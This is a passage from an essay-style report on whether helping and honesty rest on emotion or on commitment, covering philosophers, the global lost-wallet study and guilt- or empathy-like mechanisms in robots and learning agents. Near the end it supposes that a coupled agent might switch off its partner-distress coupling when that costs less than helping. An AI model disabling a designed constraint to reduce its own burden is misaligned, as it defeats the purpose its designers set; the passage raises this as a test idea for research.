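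A kidney donor has to keep to her decision through months of medical tests, which is longer than any single episode of concern lasts. She may feel concern again whenever she thinks of someone on dialysis, or she may have made up her mind and stopped relying on her feelings. In either case, a disposition or a decision lasts through the tests, and the emotion at most starts or renews it.

The emotions also differ in their targets. People usually feel gratitude toward someone who helped them and anger toward someone who wronged them. They can in principle feel empathic concern for anyone in need, though for most people it weakens with distance. None of the three fits the finder of the wallet very well, since its owner is an absent stranger.

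Anger seems to depend most on an audience. Fehr and Gächter's players did not know one another's identities, but the experimenters could see each player's choices. In 2007 Kurzban and two colleagues found that people spent little on punishing someone who had cheated a stranger if nobody, not even the experimenters, would know about the punishment, and considerably more if others would find out. Bartlett and DeSteno's grateful participants were face to face with the person who wanted help, so their experiment cannot show how gratitude affects helping when nobody would know.

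In 1986, Batson's group tested whether empathic concern increases helping even in secret. Students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student, and later received an invitation to spend time with her. In the secret version, they replied in a sealed envelope and believed that nobody else would read the notes and that Janet would never learn anyone had asked them. Students who had tried to imagine how Janet felt offered her more time than those who had read the notes objectively, both in secret and in public. A later replication with 280 students only partly reproduced this result. Students who felt more empathy still helped more, but asking them to imagine Janet's feelings did not significantly increase their help.

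The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some students may have feared divine punishment for ignoring someone they felt sorry for. A sealed envelope would not remove that fear, since an omniscient god would still know what they did. Nobody has systematically tested this explanation, according to the encyclopedia. If it is right, empathic concern should increase secret helping less among people who don't believe in such a god.

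## Duty, identity and resolve as rivals to emotion

Guilt and empathic concern may explain why people help others but not why they make sacrifices. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, distinguished sympathy from commitment as motives for helping. If knowing about the torture of others makes you sick, your motive is sympathy. If it does not make you feel worse, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your motive is commitment. Elsewhere in this report, "commitment" means a lasting disposition, but Sen uses it for the motive behind a particular choice, so "acting on principle" is a clearer name for his idea.

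Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, explains how Sen defines acting on principle. Sen first describes it as choosing an act that you believe will leave you worse off than some available alternative. But sometimes the right act is also the one that benefits you most. To cover these cases, Sen asks whether you would have made the same choice if you had not expected it to be the best one for you. If so, you acted on principle.

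Suppose picturing the owner's panic upsets the finder of the wallet as much as losing 400 euros would. Returning it costs her 300 euros but ends that distress, so she is better off by the equivalent of 100 euros. Similarly, Ben returns Anna's money when guilt would make keeping it feel worse. Sen says behaviour based on sympathy is "in an important sense egoistic". If he is right, emotion explains only the help that leaves the helper better off on balance, and real sacrifices need another explanation.

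### Objections to Sen

One objection is that a person can act from an emotion without acting to relieve it. On Peacock's reading, an action is based on sympathy only if the person is motivated by the prospect of feeling better and would not have acted without it. A finder who feels for the owner and simply wants him to have his money does not meet this condition, even if she feels better afterwards. Most of Batson's students who felt strongly for Elaine took her place even when they could easily have left. Peacock adds that Sen later recognised a kind of altruism in which the other person's well-being "remains a separate concern", and groups it with acting on principle.

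This objection seems right. Sen's distinction still holds, but it separates self-interested motives from other motives, and both groups include emotions. Sen has therefore not shown that emotion explains the wrong thing.

Economists may instead object that if the finder returned the wallet, she must have preferred to. A theorist can add a taste for honesty to her preferences, but that makes the theory as hard to test as the Humean claim that a desire lies behind every act. *Rational Fools* suggests that people have more than one ranking of their options and also rank the rankings. For example, a man can prefer steak tonight and wish he preferred vegetables.

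Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, argues that people can follow rules that take them beyond their own goals, even if those goals are unselfish. Elsewhere he imagines an airline passenger who is enjoying the view when his neighbour asks him to lower the window shade so that the neighbour can play a computer game. The passenger agrees, though he sees no value in the game. Philip Pettit doubts that anyone could act on a goal that is not their own, and the passenger does seem to have a goal of his own, to be considerate. But being considerate need not involve much feeling, so the rest of Sen's case can survive Pettit's objection.

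Sen says little about how someone manages to act on principle while holding 300 euros. Three philosophers have tried to explain this without relying mainly on emotion.

### Refusing to think again

Holton's explanation starts from the claim that temptation affects judgement as well as desire. By the sixth day of her search, the finder wants the money more, and if she reconsiders, she may well decide that keeping it is reasonable, since she has done her best and the owner has probably given up. Someone with a firm resolution avoids reconsidering. She can remind herself of what she decided and why, as long as she does not treat the question as open.

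Walter Mischel's experiments with young children fit this view. The children could have a small treat at once or a better one if they waited. On average they waited more than 11 minutes when both treats were out of sight, but less than 6 when either was visible. Holton also relied on research suggesting that willpower tires like a muscle, but a 2016 replication in 23 laboratories found an effect close to zero. That result weakens his account of why resolutions fail, but does little to weaken the idea that they work by keeping people from reconsidering a decision.

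Resolutions probably come closest to working without emotion, since someone can decline to reopen a question while feeling nothing. But the finder had resolved nothing when she first saw the wallet, so Holton's account explains her week of searching better than her first minute on the path. She also needs a way to keep the question closed when events keep raising it, as a letter from her landlord would. Dread of feeling like a thief might turn her attention away from it.

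### What people cannot bring themselves to do

Some people seem not to need willpower, because they could not bring themselves to give in. Harry Frankfurt's example is Martin Luther, who supposedly declared that he could do no other. Luther was physically able to recant and knew how to do it. In *The Importance of What We Care About*, Frankfurt calls his inability "volitional necessity" and distinguishes it from addiction. An addict may fight a craving he wishes he did not have, whereas someone like Luther does not want to be able to act differently, because the limit on his will comes from what he cares about. A person like this who finds lost cash might consider pocketing it and discover that she can't, or she might never see it as an option.

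Frankfurt thinks that caring and love are mainly matters of the will. His own examples make this hard to accept. In one, a mother concludes that it would be best to give up her child but finds, when the time comes, that she cannot do it. Her will overrides her considered judgement, and most of us would guess that it does so because of what she feels for the child. Frankfurt can reply that these feelings come from her love and are only part of it. But the example gives no reason to think that she would still be unable to give up the child if she didn't have them.

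Volitional necessity can also hold people to bad conduct, as when a gang member can't bring himself to testify about a murder. And it is hard to detect. If the finder returns 300 euros, we can't tell whether she was unable to keep the money or merely chose not to, and she may not know herself until she is tempted by a larger sum, such as 30,000 euros.

### Being someone who would not do that

Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, thinks that obligations come from people's conceptions of who they are. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), a practical identity is a description under which someone values herself and finds her life worth living, such as being a mother, a doctor or an honest person. Someone who finds 300 euros and wants to keep them can step back from that desire and ask whether to act on it. The desire alone does not give her a reason to keep the money. If she values herself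 as an honest person, and no honest person would keep it, her identity rules it out, because keeping it would mean giving up part of what she values in herself.

Korsgaard admits that an identity can survive a few violations. A woman who keeps one lost wallet will probably still think of herself as honest next month, and she may know this when she picks it up. The threat of losing her identity therefore deters her least when she is tempted to make a single exception, and most temptations are of this kind.

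G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso could live by a code of strength and honour and feel as bound by it as any honest person feels bound by honesty. Korsgaard replies that the Mafioso's obligation is real, but that anyone who values a particular identity must also value humanity, which his code violates. Even if her argument succeeds, it shows only that he ought to give up the code, and he can continue to act on it in the meantime.

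Commitment based on identity need not be Kantian. *Instrumental Rationality versus Practical* (2016) examines whether Sen's criticism of economic rationality requires him to accept a Kantian view, on which acting from commitment means following the categorical imperative. But Peacock quotes Sen as saying that much principled action focuses on class and community, which are larger than the individual but don't include everyone.

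Anderson (2000), in *Beyond Homo Economicus*, explains people's obedience to social norms through their membership in particular groups. A child who thinks of her family as people who work together to run a household has a reason to do her chores that does not depend on pocket money, praise or fear of punishment. Anderson borrows Margaret Gilbert's idea of a "plural subject", a group whose members regard themselves as a "we" and take each other to share a commitment to some goal or principle.

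A person belongs to several such groups and also has private wishes, and these often conflict. Anderson thinks people resolve these conflicts by reasoning about which consideration applies, as a judge decides which court has jurisdiction, rather than by weighing one wish against another. If so, the finder may regard her rent as urgent and still think it has no bearing on what happens to another person's money, however much is in the wallet. Anderson's account also has a weakness. She says members stay committed only while enough others do their part, so someone who came to believe everyone else keeps lost wallets might stop feeling bound to return them.

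### When "we" make demands on "me"

An identity explains why someone would want to do her duty, but duty often feels like pressure. In *The moral psychology of obligation*, Tomasello (2020) describes the feeling as "I don't want to, but I have to". He compares most basic motives to carrots and obligation to a stick.

Tomasello traces the pressure to collaboration. At some point in human evolution, people had to find food together or die. They looked for good partners and worried about being good partners themselves. They also protested when a partner behaved badly, which gave him a chance to reform before they dropped him. People then learned to make the same complaint against themselves. Someone tempted to cheat can anticipate what her partner would say, see that it would be fair, and hold herself back on behalf of the "we" they both belong to. Chimpanzees sometimes hunt monkeys in groups,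 but Tomasello reports that they don't rebuke poor partners or feel obliged to share the meat fairly.

Experiments with children support part of this account. Katharina Hamann and colleagues found in 2011 that three-year-olds shared rewards more equally after working together for them than after working side by side or finding them. Chimpanzees showed no such difference. But the children were dividing small prizes in front of a partner, so the experiment provides little evidence about temptation in private.

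Tomasello is hardly a rival to the emotional theories, because guilt is part of his account of obligation. He thinks guilt involves accepting that another person's complaint is legitimate, and he disagrees with the cruder view that it is just an unpleasant feeling people try to avoid. The wallet case is also awkward for him, because the finder and the owner have never worked together. He would have to appeal to their membership of the same cultural group, since he thinks children develop a wider sense of obligation towards their own group but not towards outsiders. People should then be less likely to return a foreign tourist's wallet than a neighbour's.

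### Seventeen thousand lost wallets

Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) ran a real version of the wallet case in *Civic honesty around the globe*. Research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, museums, post offices, hotels and public offices in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each time, the assistant told an employee that he had found the wallet in the street, asked them to take care of it and left. Each wallet was a transparent case with a grocery list, a key and three business cards that gave a fictitious owner's name and email address. Some held no money, and others held local currency worth about 13 dollars. The researchers recorded whether anyone wrote to the owner within 100 days.

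Employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with it. Money increased reporting in 38 of the 40 countries and did not significantly reduce it in any. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing about 94 dollars. They asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading economists to predict the American results, and neither group predicted them correctly.

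| Money in the wallet | Reported in the three countries | Public's prediction for the US | Economists' prediction for the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| About 13 dollars | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| About 94 dollars | 72% | 55% | 66% |

Fear of punishment does not seem to explain the pattern, since it did not change meaningfully with security cameras, bystanders or differences in American state law. When the researchers collected a sample of wallets, they got back more than 98 per cent of the money, so employees were not returning the wallets and keeping the cash. Surveys provided no evidence that people expect a larger reward for returning a wallet with more money.

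Cohn and colleagues explain the results with a model in which two motives compete with greed and laziness. In simplified form, an employee reports the wallet if

A + T > m + e

where m is the money, e is the effort of writing, A is concern for the owner and T is "theft aversion", the dislike of seeing oneself as a thief. If more money makes people more honest, A and T together must grow by more than a dollar for each extra dollar in the wallet. Most people care less about a stranger's dollar than about their own. If concern for the owner grows by 30 cents per dollar, for example, theft aversion has to grow by more than 70.

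The key helped separate the two motives because it was useful only to the owner. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money and a key than one with the same money and no key, which is good evidence of concern for the owner. In surveys, people said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money, but the key made no reliable difference to their answers.

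The experiment therefore supports the idea that people resist seeing themselves as thieves, as Korsgaard would expect, but it does not show that they resist without emotion. Someone may say that keeping the wallet would "feel like stealing" because she judges that it would be theft or because she expects to be ashamed. Anticipated guilt about doing wrong would produce the same behaviour.

Money may also have helped because it made a scam seem less likely. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China*, described the wallets to 1,052 people in China. Their participants also reported theft aversion and concern for the owner, but they were more suspicious of a scam when the wallet had no money than when it had a large sum. In Chinese online discussions, people had worried that an owner might pretend the wallet had been full of cash and accuse the finder of stealing it. If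 employees elsewhere had similar suspicions, some of the apparent increase in honesty came from their being less suspicious of wallets with money.

An email is also an imperfect measure of honesty. FORRT's replication record for *Civic honesty around the globe* lists one replication, in China in 2023, with a mixed result. Email responses were about as rare as before, but the researchers recovered more wallets than expected from the original figures, so some employees who never emailed had evidently kept the wallets safe.

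The employees were also in a different position from the woman on the path. Scientific American notes that the study does not show what passers-by do with wallets they find in the street. Employees at a reception desk are expected to look after visitors' property, and a stranger had just seen them take the wallet. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, suggests that they may also have followed the example of the person who handed it in, who had apparently chosen not to keep it.

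### Moral identity and sacred values

Psychologists have tried to measure moral identity, which is how much being a good person matters to people's view of themselves. Karl Aquino and Americus Reed published the best-known questionnaire in 2002. It lists nine traits, such as caring, fair and honest, and asks people how important these are to their sense of self. In 2016 Hertz and Krettenauer combined 111 studies and found a modest average correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour. Moral identity therefore accounts for about 5 per cent of the differences in people's moral behaviour.

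The questionnaire also can't show that identity works without emotion. On some of its items, people report whether they would feel good about having these traits or be ashamed of them. A high score may therefore reflect a readiness to feel shame as much as a belief about who they are.

Experiments that remind people of their moral standards have been less convincing. In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed that people cheat only as much as they can without having to think of themselves as dishonest. They reported that trying to recall the Ten Commandments stopped students from cheating on a test they marked themselves. Ten years later, a replication with more than 4,000 participants found no such effect. The proposal may still be right, and if so it would confirm Korsgaard's worry that an identity tolerates small exceptions.

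Other research concerns sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or other ordinary goods. The economist Timur Kuran, whom Anderson discusses, argues that values differ from preferences because people experience them as obligations that are not open to trade-offs. In 2000, Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on saving a boy or on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even if he finally saved the boy. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought better of him for deliberating longer. People apparently think that some questions should not be reopened, much as Holton recommends for resolutions.

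Offering money can even backfire. In 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues presented Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees with hypothetical peace deals that required them to give up something such as land or the right of return. Among participants who regarded what they would give up as sacred, adding money to the deal increased anger and support for violence, while a painful symbolic concession by the other side reduced both. If outrage protects sacred values from bargaining, those values are poor evidence for commitment without emotion.

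In 2012, Gregory Berns and colleagues tested whether people's commitment to their values depends more on rules or on feelings. Participants in a brain scanner read statements of values and could later earn up to 100 dollars by signing the opposite of what they believed. The statements they refused to sell were associated with activity in areas that researchers link to retrieving rules, and not with signs of weighing costs and benefits. But statements that offended these values were also associated with activity in the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. Inferring a thought process from an active brain area is also risky, since most areas have several functions.

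Sacred values may also be less firm than people claim. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that people often backed away from such a value when asked to think of counterexamples. Most of this research also uses hypothetical offers, so participants lose nothing by refusing.

### Guilt as a backup for duty

The philosopher Patricia Greenspan defends a position between these accounts and the emotional ones. In *Practical Guilt* (1995) she argues that morality as a whole depends on emotion to motivate people, though an individual may make a moral judgement, or act on one, without feeling anything. Children learn simple rules together with emotions such as guilt, and this early training gives the rules their force. An adult can then keep a promise simply because she promised.

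Emotion matters most when that reason no longer motivates her enough. Greenspan argued in *Emotions and Reasons* (1988) that an emotion can counteract weakness of will. On the sixth day, the finder may still know that the money belongs to someone else, but the thought moves her less. If she feels uneasy whenever she sees the wallet on her kitchen table, ending the unease gives her a second reason to act. The owner's claim is abstract and easy to put off, but she feels the discomfort now and will keep feeling it until she does something about it.

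This seems the most plausible way to combine the evidence. It allows for Holton's resolute person and Korsgaard's honest person, and it explains why people with weak guilt can state the rules but break them under temptation. It also fits the finding that patients with ventromedial damage worked as hard as other people for themselves but less hard for a stranger. However, nobody has shown that these patients felt a duty to the stranger that then stopped motivating them.

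The backup can fail because the finder can end her unease without returning the wallet. She could put it in a drawer, or persuade herself that the owner is rich. The tiredness that makes her duty seem stale may also make such excuses more attractive. A resolution not to reconsider whether to return the wallet would help her, so emotion may need support from resolve as often as the reverse.

Greenspan's view also changes how Sen's test applies. On the first day, the finder would have looked for the owner even if keeping the money had not troubled her, so she was acting on principle. By the sixth day, she was still looking for the same owner, but she might have stopped if her guilt had gone.

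## Emotion-like mechanisms in designed agents

Whenever the finder notices the wallet on her kitchen table, her unease interrupts whatever else she is doing. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought emotion in general works by interrupting. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had argued in 1963 that human thinking, unlike a computer program, involves emotion and serves many motives at once. Simon answered in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) with a theory of how an information processor could do both.

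Simon assumed that people can attend to only a few things at a time, so they have to pursue their goals in turn. A hungry man can finish his letter before he eats, but he has to stop writing if the curtains catch fire. People therefore also need a process that constantly watches for urgent needs and can set the current goal aside. Simon identified emotion with this interruption. Bodily needs, anxious thoughts and sudden events such as a loud noise can all trigger it. He thought social life is especially emotional because other people are the most active and unpredictable part of anyone's surroundings. Practice makes interruptions rarer. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to watch the road, but learns with experience to ride and talk at the same time.

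An interruption can protect a commitment or end it. The finder's unease may stop her from putting the wallet in a drawer, but fear of her landlord may also stop her from looking for the owner. Simon's theory explains how an urgent goal takes over but offers little guidance on which goals should count as urgent. Oatley and Johnson-Laird's later theory (1987) also ties emotion to interruptions and conflicts among goals.

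Simon was describing people, but engineers have since built mechanisms of this general kind into artificial agents. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work and defines artificial emotion as the integration of emotion states into a system's internal representations and decisions. Such a state is a functional emotion, because it has some of the effects of an emotion whether or not the system feels anything. In one of the survey's examples, a robot with a battery sensor moves more cautiously as its power runs down, although nobody programmed it to be anxious.

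A designer who wants an agent to help others can give it a disposition to help even when helping lowers its return, or can make helping increase its return. "Return" can mean the goods an agent ends up with, such as food or points, or everything its program maximises, including any penalty for guilt. Ben ended up poorer by repaying Anna, but his guilt made him prefer it. Likewise, a program that maximises its reward minus a guilt penalty can prefer to help even when helping leaves it with fewer goods. It is fairer to test whether the agent gives up goods to help, and how much pressure it takes to make it stop, than to require it to act against its total reward, which Ben didn't do either.

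*Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation*, by Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo, describes an agent called Max who wants a chocolate and can get one only by stealing Mary's. Each of Max's values has a number for its importance and a list of conditions that violate it. Before acting, he predicts how each plan would make him feel. The pleasure he expects rises with the importance of the plan's goal and its chance of success, and falls with the effort required. If the plan would violate a value, he also expects shame. Max gives up the chocolate if honesty matters more to him, but he steals it if he wants it badly enough. The designers accept this because they want believable characters, not an ideal moral agent.

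### A robot that loses its weapons

Max's shame is anticipated, whereas the best-known design for a guilty robot works after the harm. *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) presents a prototype in which guilt changes what a military robot does next. *Moral Emotions for Robots* (Arkin) explains that the guilt is meant to make its cause less likely to recur. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner) gives the details.

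The adaptor works alongside an "ethical governor", which checks each planned attack against rules from the laws of war. In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a protected cultural site. The adaptor responds when an attack the governor allowed turns out worse than the robot predicted.

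After each attack, the robot estimates the damage and compares it with its earlier prediction. The adaptor then adds guilt according to the rule

guilt added = a × (β − θ), where β = σ₁n₁ + σ₂n₂ + σ₃n₃ + σ₄n₄ + τ

Each n measures one kind of harm, and each σ is its weight. The term τ comes from human operators, who can criticise the robot, and θ is a threshold they set at the start of the mission. The factor a lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for more important missions. The test scenarios used the following weights.

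| Harm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target justified | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target justified | 25 |

In the main example, an unmanned helicopter carried guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun. It predicted no harm to civilians and dropped a bomb on an enemy unit, but the blast killed two noncombatants and badly damaged a building. Arkin and colleagues count each of these misjudgements as one unit of excess and omit θ and τ. They set a to 0.75 for a mission of medium importance, so the added guilt is 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75.

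The helicopter's guilt total can only rise during a mission. The adaptor disables each class of weapon at its own guilt threshold, which is lowest for the most destructive weapons. With its guilt at 57.75, the helicopter could no longer use its bombs, so it attacked the next target with missiles. The missiles killed more noncombatants than it had predicted, and its guilt reached the maximum of 100. The adaptor then disabled every weapon, so the helicopter could only do tasks such as reconnaissance until an operator overrode the restriction or reviewed the mission.

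This guilt constrains the robot even when that reduces its success, since the bombs might have destroyed the second target more effectively. A strong desire can override Max's shame, but the adaptor doesn't weigh guilt against anything. It removes options, as Schelling's driver does when she pulls off her steering wheel. However, the robot has no temptation to fire, because it gains nothing from a successful attack. The commitment belongs mostly to the designers, who decided in advance when the robot should be unable to shoot.

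Arkin and colleagues also made guilt weaker on more important missions. The same bomb would have added 77 points of guilt on a mission of low importance, but only 38.5 on one of high importance. Noncombatant deaths justified by the target's importance add very little. With these weights, the robot could kill 199 such noncombatants on an important mission without reaching 100 points. Arkin and colleagues stress that the numbers are arbitrary placeholders, but the scaling is part of the design, and it makes guilt weakest when the military reasons for attacking are strongest. Someone designing for commitment has no reason to copy this, even though a person's guilt might well shrink in the same circumstances.

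### Guilt in evolving populations

The adaptor's guilt lasts because the robot isn't allowed to discard it. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025) examines when guilt would last among agents that copy successful agents. As O'Connor points out, evolutionary games explicitly represent only players, strategies and payoffs, to which Cimpeanu and colleagues add a guilt level for each agent.

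Pairs of agents play a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, or by 4 in some runs. An agent's guilt level starts at zero and rises by 1 whenever it defects. Some agents have an infinite guilt threshold and never react to guilt. Others have a threshold of zero, so after a single defection they have to punish themselves, which lowers their payoff by γ and reduces their guilt. Some of these agents then switch to cooperating, while others keep defecting and lose γ each time.

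An agent with non-social guilt feels guilty about its own defection whatever its partner feels. An agent with social guilt feels guilty only if its partner does too, and the effort of finding out reduces its payoff by an extra amount, s. Both kinds of guilt concern a wrong done to someone else, so the names can mislead.

Suppose γ is 1.5, s is 0.1 and the benefit of cooperation is 2. The table gives the total payoff over ten rounds to the agent named on the left. Both guilty types start by defecting and then cooperate if they feel guilty.

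| | Against a guiltless defector | Against social guilt | Against non-social guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiltless defector | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Social guilt | −1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Non-social guilt | −10.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

When paired with a defector, the non-socially guilty agent repents after the first round and starts cooperating, so the defector exploits it for the other nine. The socially guilty agent finds that the defector feels no guilt, so it keeps defecting and loses only the payoff it gives up to check. Both types do well with guilty partners.

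In a population where everyone meets everyone, non-social guilt therefore died out. Social guilt has the advantage over guiltless defection if

γ + (n + 1)s < (n − 1)(b − c)

where n is the number of rounds, b the benefit of cooperation to the partner and c its cost. With the numbers above, this means that γ + 11s must be below 9, so checking has to be cheap. Guilt also has to hurt enough. If γ were less than c, agents that felt guilty and defected anyway would do better than agents that reformed, because paying for guilt in every round would be cheaper than cooperating. In the simulations, social guilt was most common when γ was about equal to c. Above that level, unconditional cooperators, who have no guilt to pay for, tended to displace the guilty agents, and defectors then exploited the cooperators.

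Even when conditions favour social guilt, it loses its advantage once almost everyone is guilt-prone, because an agent's payoff is then 0.1 higher if it doesn't check its partner. Non-social guilt spreads, defectors return to exploit the agents that have it, and social guilt regains its advantage. Similarly, Frank's cooperators stop scrutinising their partners once most people are honest, which lets defectors exploit them.

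The results changed when agents could meet and copy only their neighbours. On a square grid of 900 agents with four neighbours each, and a benefit of 2, social guilt dominated for values of γ from about 1 to 8, provided that the cost of checking was 0.1 or less. Guilty agents survived in clusters, where they mostly met one another or unconditional cooperators. Cimpeanu and colleagues also tried networks of 1,000 agents in which a few hubs have many connections and most agents have few. On these networks, with a benefit of 4, non-social guilt became common over the whole range of costs they tested. Not all of the cooperation was due to guilt, because clustering also protects cooperators who have no guilt.

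A guilty agent that has begun to cooperate does give up goods, since it earns 1 in each round with a cooperating partner and could earn 2 by defecting. But it keeps cooperating only because its strategy is fixed while the pair plays. Afterwards it compares its payoff with another agent's and tends to copy the more successful one, so guilt disappears from the population when other strategies earn more. This is appropriate in a theory of how guilt evolved, but in a system of working agents it would mean losing the disposition to guilt just when defection became more profitable.

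Neither kind of guilt would have helped with the wallet on the path. A finder with social guilt would have had nobody whose guilt she could check, and agents in the model feel guilt only after they do wrong. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that engineers could equip agents with guilt and place them in a network to get the most cooperation. But an engineer who controls every agent could make them all cooperate unconditionally. Guilt becomes useful when some of the agents come from elsewhere and might be defectors. Social guilt is then safer because defectors can't exploit it.

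### Sharing another agent's hunger

Guilt in these models is a counter attached to particular acts. In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed starting with the agent's own survival instead. They wanted to design machines that, like living things, have to keep internal states such as energy within a safe range, a process called homeostasis. In 2023 they joined Leonardo Christov-Moore and others in proposing artificial empathy as a way to prevent antisocial robots.

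In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) similarly want a robot's morality to grow out of its own bodily needs and its experience with others. If it saw one agent hit another and heard a cry of pain, it should feel something like anger or compassion, reproach the attacker and perhaps step in. But they also treat shame as the expectation of social punishment. A robot with only that kind of shame would have no reason to return a wallet if it was sure nobody would find out. Adam Smith's wrongdoer, by contrast, is ashamed even when nobody else knows what he did.

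Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, put part of this programme to the test. Each agent in their simulations has a "drive", a number that grows as its energy moves away from the ideal level, and it learns to act in ways that reduce the drive. In homeostatic coupling, one agent's well-being falls when another's does. Here the agent minimises

D = D_self + 0.5 × D_partner

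Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of agent. The first had no information about its partner's energy, the second could observe it, the third was coupled to it but could not observe it, and the fourth was coupled to it and could observe it.

In the simplest environment, one agent has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner that cannot act. Each has either high or low energy, and high energy turns low with a probability of 10 per cent per step unless the agent eats. The drive is about 0.05 at high energy and 3 at low energy. Suppose the agent with food has high energy and its partner has low energy. Over one step, passing the food reduces a coupled agent's drive by half of 2.95, or about 1.5. Eating would only prevent a 10 per cent chance of its drive rising by 2.95, an expected benefit of about 0.3, so the agent should pass the food. If both have low energy, eating reduces the agent's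 drive by 2.95 and passing reduces it by only 1.5, so it should feed itself first.

Agents that could observe their partner's hunger but were not coupled to their partner did not learn to help, because passing food gained them nothing. Coupled agents did learn to help. Those that could not observe their partner passed food often and indiscriminately, while those that could passed it more selectively, when their partner was hungry.

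The same pattern appeared in two harder environments. In the first, the agent had to fetch food from one end of a row of five positions and carry it to a partner trapped at the other end. In the second, two agents moved freely in a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until its partner fed it. The uncoupled agents in the field did not learn to keep their partners alive, even though they might have had a selfish reason to do so, since a partner could rescue them later.

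Yoshida and Man also removed the agent's direct access to its partner's state. Each agent instead displayed an "expression", a list of five numbers that depended on its energy. The agent learned a decoder that estimated its own energy from its own expression, then applied the decoder to its partner's expression. With the trained decoder, coupled agents that also observed their partner kept both alive for about 2,600 to 2,800 steps on average in the fetching task, compared with roughly 350 for agents that only observed. Coupled agents did fairly well even with an untrained decoder, and Yoshida and Man could not fully explain why.

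The agent that sees hunger and does nothing resembles Damasio's patients, who could "know but not feel". But Yoshida and Man showed by analysis that eating is always best for an uncoupled agent in the simplest environment, so its failure to help there follows from how they set up the reward. This is not evidence that a person, or a machine with other goals, needs to share someone's distress in order to help. Coupling was enough for agents to learn a sequence of fetching, carrying and giving that nobody had programmed step by step, which is the more informative finding.

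Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the comparison in a smaller agent that plans by simulating its own future states and does not learn, which made it possible to calculate exactly when the agent helps. In one task, the agent had an energy of 0.55 and its partner 0.20. The agent gave the partner its only food if the coupling strength exceeded about 0.91, so the partner's distress had to count almost as much as its own. Helping left the agent with 0.54 instead of the 0.79 it would have had by eating the food, and raised the partner from 0.19 to 0.44. The agent stopped helping when Sanyal switched off the coupling or fed in false information about the partner.

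These agents do give up goods. But on the score that Sanyal's agent uses to choose, passing is 0.4 points worse than eating when there is no coupling and about 0.08 points better when coupling is 0.95. Sanyal argues that coupling is not just a renamed bonus for helping, because the partner's distress changes the agent's internal state before the agent evaluates its options. This mechanism is different and makes the agent easier to inspect, but it makes little difference to the test. With either coupling or a bonus, the designer sets a number and the agent helps if the number is high enough.

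Sanyal also made survival harder. In a corridor where the agent had to fetch food and carry it past a hazard, it helped at every coupling strength from 0.25 upwards when its energy needs were low. When they were medium or high, it did not help at any strength tested, up to 1. This would be a failure of commitment if the agent gave its partner too little weight compared with its own worsening state, but not if the rescue was impossible in the time available.

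None of these agents could escape its partner's distress, whereas some of Batson's students could leave instead of helping Elaine. A coupled agent shares its partner's distress in a crude sense and acts to reduce the total, so it resembles a person relieving her own discomfort more than someone with empathic concern. A program that minimises its own drive would switch off the coupling if that took less effort than helping. An experiment that offered this choice would be a much harder test of the disposition to help than a shortage of food is.

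### Learning agents with social rewards

Another method is to put other agents' results directly into the reward that an agent learns to maximise. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took the model of envy and guilt that Krajbich and colleagues fitted to brain-injured patients and extended it to groups of learning agents. At each step, agent i receives

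u_i = r_i − (α/(N − 1)) Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − (β/(N − 1)) Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

where r_i is its own reward, N is the number of agents and the two sums, over the other agents, again stand for envy and guilt. Because agents earn rewards at different times, the model compares e, a running total of each agent's recent rewards in which older ones gradually fade.

Five agents played two video games in which each apple collected earned a reward of 1. In Cleanup, apples stop growing if waste fills a nearby aquifer, so someone has to leave the orchard to clean it. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and never grow back in a patch that has been stripped bare. In both games, an agent does best in the short run by collecting apples and leaving the cleaning or restraint to others. Agents could also fine one another.

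Ordinary learning agents did badly in both games. In Cleanup, guilt improved the group's results, but envy did not. In Harvest, a single envious agent helped the group a lot, while guilt helped only a little even when all five agents had it. The envious agent fined those who took too much. The other four agents had no social disposition and held back because over-harvesting had become unprofitable, so Harvest mostly shows how one agent's anger-like motive can give the others a selfish reason to behave well.

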